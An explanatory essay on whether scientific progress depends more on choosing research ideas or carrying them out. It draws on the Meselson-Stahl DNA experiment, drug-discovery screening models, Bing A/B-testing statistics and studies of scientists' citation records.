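# How much of scientific progress comes from choosing ideas rather than carrying them out

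## What is the difference between choosing an idea and carrying it out?

Every empirical research project involves both idea selection and execution. Idea selection means deciding which problem, hypothesis, approach or experiment to pursue, and when to stop. Execution means carrying out that choice by building, coding, running experiments, measuring and analysing. The two draw on different skills and require different resources, so anyone who funds science or runs a laboratory has a practical reason to find out which one limits progress more.

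The question is old. In 1879 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published a note that Wible describes in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (1994) as an economic model of project selection. Peirce's rule, reprinted in *§23. Economy of Research* (2004), was to begin with the study that yields the most benefit and continue it only until starting another would yield as much. The biologist Peter Medawar wrote in 1964 that "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve", which Taylor quotes in *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (1991). The mathematician Richard Hamming told an audience in 1986 that people who do not work on important problems are unlikely to do important work.

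AI has made this question more pressing, because carrying out AI research is quickly coming to require less human work. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, cite reports that AI agents already automate a large amount of the research and development inside the leading AI companies. If machines can write the code and run the experiments, the pace of the field may come to depend on who or what chooses the experiments.

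### One project from start to finish

The experiment that showed how DNA copies itself is a good case because the two people who did it later described the parts of the work that their paper left out. In *How DNA Replicates*, Meselson and Stahl (2019) begin their story in the summer of 1954, when both were 24-year-old graduate students and neither was working on DNA replication. Their first choice was to work on that problem. They thought it was perhaps the most important open question in molecular biology, and Meselson had an idea of how to attack it. It stayed a side project for both of them, and Meselson's supervisor wanted his X-ray work finished first.

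The hypotheses that Meselson and Stahl tested came from other people. James Watson and Francis Crick had proposed that the two strands of DNA separate and each serves as the template for a new one, so every daughter molecule is half old and half new. A rival model kept the old molecule whole and built an entirely new one beside it. In a third, from the physicist Max Delbrück, the strands broke and rejoined, which would scatter old and new material along every strand. Meselson and Stahl chose a test for which the three models predicted different results. They would grow an organism on heavy atoms, switch it to light ones, and measure how heavy its DNA was after each round of copying.

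To carry out the idea, Meselson and Stahl had to invent a way to measure the density of DNA. They spun it in a salt solution until it settled where its density matched the solution's. Rubidium chloride, which the stockroom had, wasn't dense enough even when concentrated, but caesium chloride was. Getting the method right took a couple of years.

Meanwhile they had made another choice, and it was a bad one. They decided to study a virus that infects bacteria, because Stahl had written his thesis on it, and to mark its DNA with 5-bromouracil, a heavy substitute for one of the DNA bases. They did not appreciate the flaw in this sensible-looking plan, which was that viral DNA recombines as the virus grows, joining old pieces to new, so no clean pattern could appear. After a detour into studying mutations, they dropped the virus and the label and chose again, this time using ordinary bacteria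 and nitrogen-15, a heavy form of nitrogen.

Meselson ran the first proper trial alone. Stahl had warned him not to run it in two directions at once, light to heavy and heavy to light, because he might mix up the tubes. Meselson ran it both ways anyway, confused the tubes, and for a while had an exciting but wrong result. When Stahl came back, they did the experiment properly in two days. After one generation, essentially all the DNA was halfway between heavy and light, which ruled out the model that keeps the old molecule whole. After two generations, half was intermediate and half was light, which counted against Delbrück's model. They chose one more experiment, heating the intermediate DNA to separate its strands, and found one heavy strand and one light. They then wanted to start new experiments more than they wanted to write up this one, until Delbrück shut them in a room for two days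 to produce a draft.

It is hard to say how much of this success came from choosing ideas. Execution involved much more than the decisive run, which took two days out of more than three years. The two years of trials before it were a series of small choices, each followed by a small test, and nobody could have found out that the virus was a poor choice without doing the work.

### Research taste, and where the line blurs

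Research taste is skill in choosing ideas, including judging what a result means for the next choice. Current definitions mostly agree on this but differ slightly in what they include. Jaffe and Sherburn include deciding what to conclude from an experiment. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a test of whether AI systems choose research directions as human communities do, adds choosing what to read. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste in language models, distinguishes strategic taste, which is skill in choosing a problem, from tactical taste, which is skill in choosing how to approach it. In the DNA project, deciding to study replication took strategic taste, while heating the intermediate DNA was a tactical choice.

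A researcher can choose a good idea without knowing how to carry it out. In 1954 Stahl suspected that recombination and replication were connected, and decades later this turned out to be largely right for bacterial viruses. But by his own account, his ideas for experiments at the time "were lame" and would have produced data that nobody could interpret.

Experimental taste is the usual term for the part of taste that designs and interprets experiments once somebody has chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn isolate it in AI systems by having one model describe experiments in words while a second model writes and runs the code. The division between choosing and doing is therefore workable, but it is less clean than this setup suggests, for three reasons.

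The line between choosing an idea and carrying it out depends on one's point of view. Khosrowi, in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, separates "agenda-setting" from "execution-level" tasks and counts AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as execution because people had fixed its goal. On that usage, everything after someone sets the goal is execution, including the search through a vast number of candidates. Jaffe and Sherburn would call the choice of what to try next within a fixed problem taste. Similarly, a professor may see a project as execution while the doctoral student working on it faces one hard choice after another. The definitions at the start of this section follow Jaffe and Sherburn's usage, so choosing the next experiment counts as selection, however narrow the problem.

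Interpreting results is also part of both choosing an idea and carrying it out. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, reconstructed eight machine learning projects with the help of the researchers' own annotations and writings. In one project, the researchers wanted to turn tables into prose using only a few hundred training examples. Their first design learned both to copy words from the table and to write fluent sentences. The researchers concluded from its results that copying is easy to learn from few examples and fluent writing is not, so they kept the copying half and replaced the other half with a language model that could already write. Interpreting the result and choosing the next idea were nearly the same act. In all eight projects, Li and Chen could trace the decisive change to a particular result or paper. The sample is small and probably tidy, since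 it includes only projects whose steps someone could still explain, but the DNA story follows the same pattern.

Finally, people acquire taste by running experiments. A researcher often learns within hours or days whether an experiment was informative, but may wait months or years to learn whether a problem was worth working on, so tactical taste tends to improve faster than strategic taste. Making ideas easier to carry out can therefore improve researchers' later choices as well as their immediate results. A calculation that treats choosing ideas and carrying them out as separate inputs leaves out the improvement in choices.

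### Why no percentage split exists

In the simplest model of research, there is no single percentage of progress that comes from selection. The model treats a laboratory's output as its hit rate, the share of its experiments that yield something useful, multiplied by its throughput, the number of experiments it runs in a year. Suppose Laboratory A runs 100 experiments with a hit rate of 2 per cent and gets 2 useful results, while Laboratory B runs 200 with a hit rate of 6 per cent and gets 12. Because the model multiplies hit rate by throughput, there is no single way to divide B's lead of 10 between better selection and more experiments.

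If A had B's hit rate, its output would rise from 2 to 6, a gain of 4. If it had only B's throughput, its output would rise to 4, a gain of 2. Together these gains account for 6 of the 10 results separating A from B, and the other 4 appear only when A gets both. If B had A's hit rate instead, its output would fall by 8, and if it had A's throughput, by 6. Those losses add up to 14, which is more than the whole gap. The same problem arises in epidemiology. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* points out that the fractions of a disease attributable to each of several exposures can add up to more than 100 per cent.

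Laboratory B is three times as good at selection as the other laboratory and twice as fast, so on a logarithmic scale selection accounts for about 61 per cent of the gap between them. This fairly describes how the two laboratories differ, but it does not divide B's 12 results into some that came from choosing and some that came from doing, because every result needed both.

The elasticity of each input does have a clear value. It is the percentage change in output that follows from a one per cent change in that input, with the others held fixed. Raising B's hit rate by one per cent, from 6 to 6.06, raises output by one per cent, from 12 to 12.12. Raising the number of experiments by one per cent, from 200 to 202, has the same effect. Both elasticities therefore equal 1. They are not shares, so they need not add up to 100 per cent.

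The original question therefore has to become a more exact one, and there are at least three candidates:

- How much of the difference between researchers does selection explain?
- How much would output rise if selection got slightly better and execution stayed the same?
- How much would the field lose if everyone chose at random?

The answers can be far apart. The table applies the same multiplication to three invented fields.

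| | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of the laboratories | 4 to 6% | 5% in all | 5% in all |
| Experiments a year | 100 in all | 50 to 200 | 50 to 200 |
| Hit rate if choices were random | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Share of differences due to selection | all | none | none |
| Elasticity of output to selection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss under random choice (average hit rate) | 80% | 80% | 20% |

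Everyone in Field 2 has had the same training and chooses ideas equally well, so a study comparing its laboratories would correctly find that selection explains none of the differences between them. But if they all chose at random, the field would lose four-fifths of its output. Comparisons of scientists' careers help answer only the first question. The second is relevant to estimating what a slightly better judge of experiments would add, and the third to deciding whether to replace judgement with brute-force search.

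### Complements and bottlenecks

Simple multiplication assumes a constant hit rate, which often overstates output. A laboratory that tries its most promising ideas first will see its hit rate fall as it works down the list. If B doubled its experiments to 400 and its hit rate fell from 6 to 4.5 per cent, it would get 18 results instead of 24. Its output would rise by only 50 per cent, so the elasticity of throughput would be well below 1.

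Two inputs are complements when more of one adds little without more of the other. Suppose a laboratory comes up with 50 ideas worth testing each year but can test only 20. Testing is the bottleneck, the input that limits output, so ten per cent more tests would yield two more results, while ten per cent more ideas would yield none. If the laboratory triples its capacity to 60 tests, ideas become the bottleneck. An elasticity measured today therefore holds only near today's mix of inputs, which makes it hard to use in forecasts about a world where execution is very cheap.

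The same example shows why having ideas and choosing among them need separate treatment. Choosing well matters a great deal when the laboratory can test only 20 of its 50 ideas, but once it can test all 50, choosing has no value except perhaps to get the good results sooner. The capacity to run more experiments can therefore replace judgement. It can also make judgement more valuable, if it opens up far more possible experiments than anyone could run. Which of these happens depends on the field.

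### What the record leaves out

It is hard to measure the effects of choosing an idea and carrying it out separately, because the usual signs of success, such as citations, prizes or a working product, appear only after both have happened. An unpublished null result can likewise come from a good idea tested badly or a bad idea tested well.

TastyBench tried to rank research ideas by how much they had helped the field. As a stand-in, it used citation velocity, the speed at which a paper gathers citations, which its developers call a flawed measure. They began with 200 papers on training language models by reinforcement learning and ended with 38. Every paper in the initial pool already had at least 20 citations, so the ranking left out ideas that led nowhere.

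Most ideas that researchers abandon leave no record. Khosrowi points out that funding, strategy and publication bias heavily filter which of the ideas scientists consider appear in published research. Meselson and Stahl concede that in most papers, including their own, everything seems to work right away. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, is a rare exception because it includes a section on unsuccessful attempts. One attempt used a model to score each step of an argument, but the developers judged the benefits too small for the extra computation. Another used the kind of tree search that had worked for chess and Go. Even with this section, an outsider cannot tell whether tree search was the wrong idea or a sound one that needed a better model to guide it.

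When failed projects go unpublished, the published papers can show a link between the quality of ideas and execution that doesn't exist across all projects. Suppose good and bad ideas are equally common, good and bad execution are too, and the two are unrelated. If every project is published except those with both a bad idea and bad execution, then all the published papers with bad ideas have good execution, but only half of those with good ideas do. Anyone studying only the published papers would wrongly conclude that better ideas tend to come with worse execution.

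Asking researchers afterwards helps only somewhat, because people have limited access to their own past reasoning. Li and Chen note this problem and recommend recording each step during the project. A narrower remedy is to write down judgements before the tests and compare them with the outcomes later. The correlation between the two is the judgements' predictive validity.

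## How much is good judgement worth compared with running more experiments?

If we know a judge's predictive validity, we can easily calculate how many experiments the judge's advice is worth. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas and can pursue only one. A judge reads all 100 and picks a favourite without running any experiments. A second laboratory has similar ideas but no judge, so it tests a few chosen at random and pursues the best of those. The judge's advice is worth the number of ideas the second laboratory has to test to do as well, on average, as the first.

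### The best of a hundred ideas

If the true values of ideas follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and we measure them in standard deviations from the average, a random idea is worth 0 on average. The better of two averages 0.56, the best of ten 1.54, the best of 100 2.51 and the best of 1,000 3.24. Each tenfold increase in the number of ideas adds less than the one before.

The judge scores every idea on the same scale, and the scores correlate with true value at r. If scores and values are both normally distributed, an idea with a score of s has an expected true value of r times s. The highest score among 100 ideas averages 2.51, so the true value of the judge's favourite averages r times 2.51, or 1.25 when r is 0.5. The laboratory without a judge gets 1.16 on average by testing five random ideas and 1.27 by testing six, so the judge's advice is worth about six tests.

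| Predictive validity (r) | Average true value of the favourite among 100 | Random tests needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | fewer than 2 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | about 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | about 6 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | about 9 |
| 0.8 | 2.01 | 27 or 28 |
| 1.0 | 2.51 | 100 |

Improving judgement saves more tests when the judge is already good. Going from 0.2 to 0.4 saves about two tests, while going from 0.6 to 0.8 saves about 18.

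Giving a poor judge more ideas to choose from helps little. A judge whose ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the ideas' true quality would need about 460 ideas to pick one as good, on average, as a judge at 0.6 picks from 100. A judge at 0.2 would need about 7,000 to match a judge at 0.3 choosing from 100.

Most laboratories use judgement and testing together. If the judge with r = 0.5 picks the ten most promising ideas and the laboratory tests all ten, the best of them averages about 2.2. That is much better than the judge's untested favourite (1.25) or the best of ten ideas tested at random (1.54), and not far below the best from testing all 100. Testing also makes up for some of the judge's mistakes, so raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only about 0.1 to the best of a tested shortlist, compared with 0.25 to an untested favourite.

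These figures assume that judging ideas takes no resources, which overstates the value of judgement, and that a test reveals an idea's true value exactly, which overstates the value of testing. They also assume that an idea's average value is what matters and that values follow a bell curve, and neither is always true.

### When success is rare

Drug discovery depends on the chance that a chosen compound meets a high standard, because one that is only slightly better than average is useless. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models this kind of search to help explain why drug research became less productive while its tools became far faster.

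Each candidate drug in their model has two scores. The first is how promising the candidate looks in advance, which researchers might judge from a laboratory screen, an animal test or a chemist's intuition. The second is how well the drug works in people. Researchers pursue a candidate if its first score passes a decision threshold, and the candidate counts as a success if its second score passes a reference threshold. The correlation between the two scores is again the predictive validity. A stricter decision threshold means more screening. If only the top 1 per cent of candidates pass, researchers have to screen about 100 for each one they pursue.

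Drug companies make several such decisions in a row, and the errors compound. Each stage multiplies the ratio of good candidates to bad ones by the true positive rate (the share of good candidates that pass) divided by the false positive rate (the share of bad ones that pass). Suppose a project starts with one good candidate for every 1,000 bad ones, and each stage passes half of the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad. The ratio improves tenfold at each stage, so after three stages there is one good candidate for each bad one, but the stages have also rejected seven-eighths of the good ones. If each stage passed 10 per cent of the bad candidates instead, there would be eight bad ones left for each good one.

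Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they examined, raising predictive validity by 0.1 improved the success rate of the chosen candidates more than screening ten times as many did, and in some cases it could offset a hundredfold difference in the number screened. In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues work through a case in which one candidate in 1,000 could succeed and one in 10,000 passes the screen. Raising validity from 0.4 to 0.5 lifts the success rate of the chosen candidates from 5 to 10 per cent. To get the same improvement at a validity of 0.4, researchers would need to screen about 40 times as many candidates. In a more extreme comparison, the best of 200 candidates at a validity of 0.8 has roughly a 10 per cent chance of working, compared with 2 per cent for the best of ten million at 0.2.

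More screening finds candidates with higher scores, but at a validity of 0.2, each extra point of score raises expected true value by only a fifth of a point. The rest reflects factors that affect the screen but not how the drug works in people.

The table applies the same model to four situations to show how general this result is. Each starts from a validity of 0.5, and the last two columns compare raising it to 0.6 with doing ten times as much screening.

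| Candidates that could succeed | Screened for each one chosen | Success rate of those chosen | With validity of 0.6 | With ten times the screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10 | 84% | 90% | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 19% | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Better validity beats more screening only in the third row. The size of the existing screen matters a great deal. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 is worth more than an extra 0.1 of validity, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 is not. The last two rows show that rarity on its own slightly favours more screening. Scannell and Bosley likewise found that the success rate was most sensitive to screening volume when validity was high and successes were very rare. Rarity strengthens the case for validity indirectly, because researchers looking for rare successes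 turn to very large screens, where extra volume adds little.

The starting validity matters too. If it were 0.2 in the second row, raising it by 0.1 would help more than screening ten times as many candidates, even with only 100 candidates. So the result is a good guide for a drug company that screens a million compounds with a mediocre test, but a research group with a decent sense of its field and twenty possible projects might gain more from finding another 180 projects than from improving its judgement.

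One good test can find successes with less screening than several mediocre ones. Scannell and Bosley compared them in a case where a tenth of candidates could succeed and each test passed the top tenth. With one test that had a 0.9 correlation with the outcome, researchers had to screen 14 candidates for each success they found. They had to screen 33 with two tests at 0.7, and 70 with three at 0.6. The single good test also gave a higher success rate among the candidates that passed. Adding a second test can even make the choices worse if it correlates strongly with the first but only weakly with the outcome. The same should be true of adding a second referee who shares the first one's training and blind spots.

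These differences in validity are valuable but very hard to detect. Scannell and colleagues estimate that raising the validity of all the work before human trials from 0.5 to 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters trials. It would take hundreds of cases to tell those two correlations apart with confidence. Companies also run human trials only on the drugs that scored well, so they rarely learn how the rejected ones would have done. Repeating a test doesn't show how valid it is, because a test can give the same answer every time and still predict results in patients poorly.

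Scannell and Bosley's main results use normal distributions. When they tried other distributions, the results were often similar, but not always. One departure from the normal distribution matters especially for research.

### When a few ideas produce most of the gains

Giant successes almost never occur under a normal distribution, where an idea five standard deviations above average turns up about once in 3.5 million draws. They are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, where the chance of an effect larger than x falls roughly as x to the power of minus α. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 3, an effect twice as large is eight times as rare, and if α is 2, it is only four times as rare.

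Heavy tails make extra tests far more valuable. Going from 100 exact tests to 1,000 raises the expected best value from 2.5 to 3.2 under a normal distribution. Under a heavy-tailed distribution with an α of 2, the same increase in tests more than triples the expected best value.

Real tests are noisy, however, and making one more precise takes resources that could be used to test another idea. Internet companies face this choice when they run A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to random groups of users and compare the results. With a limited number of users, a company can test a few ideas precisely or many ideas roughly. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) showed that the better choice depends on whether α is above or below 3. In its model, the company adopts every idea that looks worthwhile after its test, so it wants the largest total gain rather than a single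 winner.

Their informal argument for the number 3 starts with the random error in a test, which is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of users. If the company ignores every result that isn't several times larger than this error, the smallest effect it can detect is also proportional to 1/√n. The total value of all effects above that limit is then proportional to n to the power of (α − 1)/2.

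- If α is 3, the value of a test is proportional to n, and splitting the users among more ideas makes no difference.
- If α is 2, the value is proportional to √n. A test on a quarter of the users has half the value, so four such tests are worth twice as much as one large one.
- If α is 5, the value is proportional to n squared, and four quarter-sized tests are worth only a quarter as much as one large one.

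This reasoning applies to small tests. Once a test is very large, adding users brings diminishing returns, however heavy or light the tail is. But *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024), summarizing the result, notes that when users are scarce and the tail is light, it can be best to test a single idea on all of them.

Azevedo and colleagues then estimated α from about 1,500 tests on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The average test had about 20 million users. On the main measure, the share of searches in which people found what they wanted, α was about 1.15. A later paper by members of the same team, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), used a value of 1.31, still far below 3. By the 2018 estimates, a test with one million users would capture 75 per cent of the value of one with 20 million. Testing 20 per cent more ideas on the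 same total number of users would raise the overall gain by about 18 per cent. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes a later version of the study in which the top 2 per cent of ideas produced about 75 per cent of the gains. The journal version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), still recommends trying more ideas with smaller tests when the tail is heavy enough.

The 18 per cent figure depends on the extra ideas being as good as the ones Bing already tests. There is some evidence that they would be. In the part of Bing with the best records, about 20 per cent of ideas failed a review before they reached users, and a preliminary analysis suggested that the review did not predict well how ideas would do in real tests. If so, Bing was discarding about a fifth of its ideas almost at random.

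Bing's best-known success nearly met the same fate. In 2012 an employee suggested lengthening ad headlines with text from the line below. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a book on online experiments, the idea stayed at low priority for more than six months, until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. The change made more money than any other idea in Bing's history. People remember stories like this because the judgement was so wrong, so this one is weak evidence of how often such reviews go wrong.

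A company that runs many small, noisy tests also has to read the results sceptically, because some winners are good ideas and others were just lucky. If the distribution of the ideas' true effects has heavy tails, a modest gain is probably luck and a huge one is probably real, so the company can discount modest gains sharply and huge ones hardly at all. If the distribution is normal, it should discount every result in the same proportion.

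The case for running many small tests is weaker on the measures that Bing's engineers consider most important. For two measures of long-run use of the search engine, α was about 4, which favours a few large tests. These estimates are uncertain because hardly any idea changes either measure enough for a test to detect. Azevedo and colleagues also warn against applying the Bing results to smaller or newer products, let alone to other fields.

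Judgement can still be useful when a few ideas produce most of the gains, provided reviewers can recognise which ideas might be among those few. If 2 per cent of ideas produce three-quarters of the gains, a reviewer who discards a fifth of all ideas at random loses about a fifth of the gains. A reviewer who discards the same number, but only ideas with no chance of being in the top 2 per cent, loses very little. The correlation between reviewers' scores and results across all ideas may not distinguish between these two reviewers, because most ideas contribute little to the gains.

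### When there are too many ideas to try

So far we have assumed that the supply of ideas is fixed. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant growth*, modelled an economy in which new ideas come from combining old ones, much as a plant-breeding station crosses existing varieties to get better ones. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. A station with 100 varieties can make 4,950 different crosses, and one with 200 can make 19,900.

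Suppose one cross in 100 gives a useful new variety, and the station tries every new cross in each round. Starting from 100 varieties, it gains about 50 in the first round, then 62, 112 and 300. If it has room for only 5,000 crosses a round, it gains about 50 every time, and the list of untried crosses keeps growing. The main conclusion of *Recombinant Growth* is that growth is ultimately limited more by how many potential ideas people can turn into something usable than by how many they can think of.

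This limit is on execution, but it also makes selection more valuable, as in the earlier example of the laboratory that could test only 20 of its 50 ideas. A breeder who doubles the share of useful crosses gets twice as many new varieties from the same land. Weitzman's model is theoretical and does not show how much better than chance anyone can choose among the combinations.

### When to pay for judgement and when to pay for tests

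The cost of a test relative to a judgement matters most when there are few ideas and any improvement counts. With 100 ideas, a judge at 0.5 is worth about six tests, so reading all 100 pays only if a test costs more than about 17 times as much as a reading. The threshold is about four times for a judge at 0.8 and more than 50 times for a judge at 0.2. A clinical trial easily exceeds all of these thresholds. A small change to a web page may not, because a developer can sometimes try it for less than it costs to discuss it.

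Judgement is worth more relative to experiments when tests are unreliable. If a test's result correlates with true value at 0.8 instead of perfectly, it takes about 11 random tests to match the judge at 0.5, up from six. If the test correlates at only 0.5, it takes 100, because each test is no more accurate than the judge, and it probably costs more. Many laboratory experiments are stand-ins for the result that researchers care about, so running a large number of them may be worth less than it seems.

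When success is rare, even weak judgement can be valuable if there are many ideas to choose from. Suppose one idea in 1,000 would succeed and a laboratory can run only ten exact tests. Testing ten ideas at random gives about a 1 per cent chance of finding a success. If a judge at 0.5 first picks the ten most promising ideas from 10,000, the chance rises to more than 40 per cent. Reaching that chance with random tests would take over 500 of them. A judge at 0.2, whose advice was worth fewer than two tests in the first example, raises the chance to about 7 per cent, equal to nearly 70 random tests. If half of all ideas would succeed, ten random tests would almost certainly find one, so the laboratory would hardly need a judge.

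Someone still has to read the 10,000 ideas. With the judge at 0.5, reading them is worthwhile if testing an idea costs more than about 18 times as much as reading it. With the judge at 0.2, testing has to cost more than about 170 times as much.

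## What separates productive scientists and laboratories from the rest?

The practical value of good judgement depends partly on how much scientists differ in it. A few scientists write far more influential papers than their colleagues, and many of them do so for decades. They may choose better problems, but they may also be more skilled at running experiments, work longer hours, or have more money and assistants. To try to separate these explanations, some researchers look for patterns in thousands of publication records. Others study what happens when scientists suddenly lose colleagues or equipment, or move to a university that has more of them.

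### Luck and lasting differences

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after publication, and they repeated their tests on scientists in six other fields, including biology and economics.

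Their main finding was that a physicist's most-cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of papers he or she writes, which they call the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he ever published, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but the number of papers they wrote each year fully accounts for this. When the team shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, the timing of the most-cited papers looked no different.

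This might suggest that success is pure luck. To check, Sinatra and colleagues built a model in which every paper by every physicist draws its citations from one common pool. Under that model, two physicists who write the same number of papers should have similar records. Real records differ far more, because some people's papers do well year after year and other people's don't. Sinatra and colleagues therefore gave each scientist a fixed number, Q, and each project a potential, p:

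citations of a paper = Q × p

A project's potential, p, is drawn at random from the same distribution for every scientist. Q is the factor by which a scientist raises or lowers that potential. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 10.0, 3.3 and 1.5, so on projects of equal potential the first would get almost seven times as many citations as the third.

A scientist's Q and a project's potential, p, each roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with variances of 0.21 and 0.93. A scientist one standard deviation above the median in Q gets about 1.6 times as many citations per paper as the median scientist, and a project one standard deviation above the median in p gets about 2.6 times as many as the median project. On this scale, differences between scientists account for only about 18 per cent of the variance in citations between papers. Over a career, though,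 the luck of individual projects mostly averages out. Among scientists with 28 papers each, a typical number in this sample, Q would account for about 86 per cent of the variance in their average results.

Q also seems stable. Sinatra and colleagues calculated it separately for the first and second halves of 823 careers with at least 50 papers, and in 95 per cent of them the two values differed by no more than chance would explain. This is a little surprising if Q includes research taste and people acquire taste by running experiments. Perhaps most of the learning happens in the first few years, or citations are too crude a measure to show it. The sample also leaves out everyone who gave up research early.

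A scientist with a low Q gains little by writing more papers. According to the model, someone with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect 30 citations for the best one, while someone with a Q of 10 who writes as many can expect 250. Doubling the number of papers would add about 7 citations to the best paper in the first case and more than 50 in the second, an increase of about a fifth in both. Doubling Q would double the best paper's citations, so their elasticity is 1 with respect to Q and only about 0.3 with respect to the number of papers. Doubling either one would double total citations.

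### Could Q be taste?

The Q model assumes, but does not show, that scientists all draw projects from the same distribution and differ only in Q, the factor by which they multiply a project's potential. Read literally, this means that differences in their success come from execution rather than selection. But for scientists with many papers, Sinatra and colleagues calculate Q from the average of log citations, so it includes anything that raises citations across all of a person's papers, including a habit of choosing better projects. A scientist who chooses ordinary projects and multiplies their potential by four would have the same Q of 4, and the same citation record, as one who chooses projects with four times the ordinary potential and adds nothing.

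Modest taste in ideas would be enough to produce the usual differences in Q. Suppose one physicist chooses ideas at random, while another always picks the most promising of ten, with a predictive validity of 0.3. The second physicist's typical paper would get about 1.6 times as many citations, the same as the gap between an average scientist and one a standard deviation higher in Q. The second physicist's results would also vary about 3 per cent less, a difference too small to detect in a career of 28 papers. The model is therefore compatible with Q being mostly taste, but it provides no evidence for that view.

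Sinatra and colleagues looked for a simple explanation of Q and didn't find one. They list education, current institution, the size of the field and publication habits among the things that might affect it. The spread of Q is therefore a poor guide to how much scientists differ in taste, including the differences among AI researchers that some forecasts of AI progress assume.

Q may also reflect fame. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) starts with a model in which scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of their references. It argues that an upgraded version could reproduce the pattern that Sinatra and colleagues attributed to individual ability. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra used the Q model to separate luck from ability in science, film, music and books in *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019). *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*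 (2020) replies that some people consistently produce more popular works, but that popularity correlates so weakly with quality that the works are not much better. This objection is weaker in science if researchers mostly cite papers they have found useful, but citation counts alone can't confirm that they do.

### Exploring first, then concentrating

A constant Q doesn't allow for good and bad periods within a career. In *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017), Liu and colleagues modelled these changes as hot streaks, which are runs of works with much more impact than the person's usual output. Sinatra and colleagues had found no rise in citations just before or after a physicist's best paper, but they allowed that other measures or data might reveal one. Hot streaks can also be consistent with the random-impact rule, as long as a streak can begin at any point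 in a career.

A follow-up study, *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021), examined what people had been doing when their streaks began. It distinguishes exploration (trying varied topics or styles) from exploitation (concentrating on one). Exploration followed by exploitation was more closely linked to the start of a streak than either was alone.

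This finding bears more directly on idea selection than any other from career records. A scientist who samples several topics before settling on one is much like a laboratory that tests a shortlist before committing. Both steps matter, because sampling tests the topics and settling makes use of what the scientist has learned. But the evidence is a correlation. A scientist who stumbles on a rich topic will naturally stay with it, so concentration may result from early success as well as cause later success. The study tested several other explanations for the start of a streak, and notes that outside events probably also affect when a person switches from exploring to concentrating.

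### Better people or more hands?

In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) combined employment, publication and survey records for 78,802 professors at 262 American universities. Professors at the most prestigious universities published roughly twice as many papers a year as those at the least prestigious. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues divided each professor's papers into those written with junior members of the professor's own research group and those written without them.

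Professors averaged 1.92 papers a year in the 12 disciplines where they usually publish with their groups, compared with 1.05 in the other 13. The number they wrote without group members was nearly the same, at 0.74 and 0.78, so the extra papers were ones written with group members. Prestigious universities have far more researchers available for these groups. In the 12 group disciplines, the most prestigious tenth of universities had on average 4.2 times as many funded doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers per professor as the least prestigious tenth, and in biology 8.2 times as many. These junior researchers were hardly more productive at prestigious universities than elsewhere.

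Zhang and colleagues came closer to an experiment by comparing 778 professors who changed universities, matching those who had similar output, group sizes and prestige before they moved. Three to four years after the move, professors who had gone to universities with more funded labour had on average 0.9 more group members than those who had gone to universities with less.

This comparison shows that available labour makes groups larger, but not directly that it produces more papers. For that, Zhang and colleagues rely on the correlation between group size and output. They count people as group members only if their names appear on the professor's papers, so a productive group will tend to look larger than an unproductive one of the same size. Labour also doesn't fully explain the link between prestige and output, because with each step up a ten-step scale of prestige, professors published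 about 0.06 more papers a year with their groups and 0.04 more without them.

Zhang and colleagues count papers without assessing them, which is the more serious limitation for judging idea selection. A professor with twice as many students could publish twice as many papers on the same poor idea. In an earlier study, *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) examined prominence as well as productivity. They used matched pairs of computer scientists to separate the effect of training at a prestigious university from the effect of working at one, and found that the place of work drove both productivity and prominence.

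More recent evidence also suggests that highly cited work depends on the institution, while the number of papers depends more on the individual scientist. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) finds that professors in the United States who trained abroad publish 1.13 more papers a year than other professors, and 0.89 more when compared with professors of the same rank in the same field, institution and year. They also publish 0.09 more papers a year that rank among the most-cited 1 per cent, but that gap almost disappears in the second comparison.

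Garro-Marín, Kahn and Lang conclude in *Do Elite Universities Overpay Their Faculty?* that elite universities pay high salaries because they hire the most valued professors. If those professors are also better at choosing problems, comparing people only with colleagues at the same institution removes some of the differences in that skill, along with the differences in money and labour.

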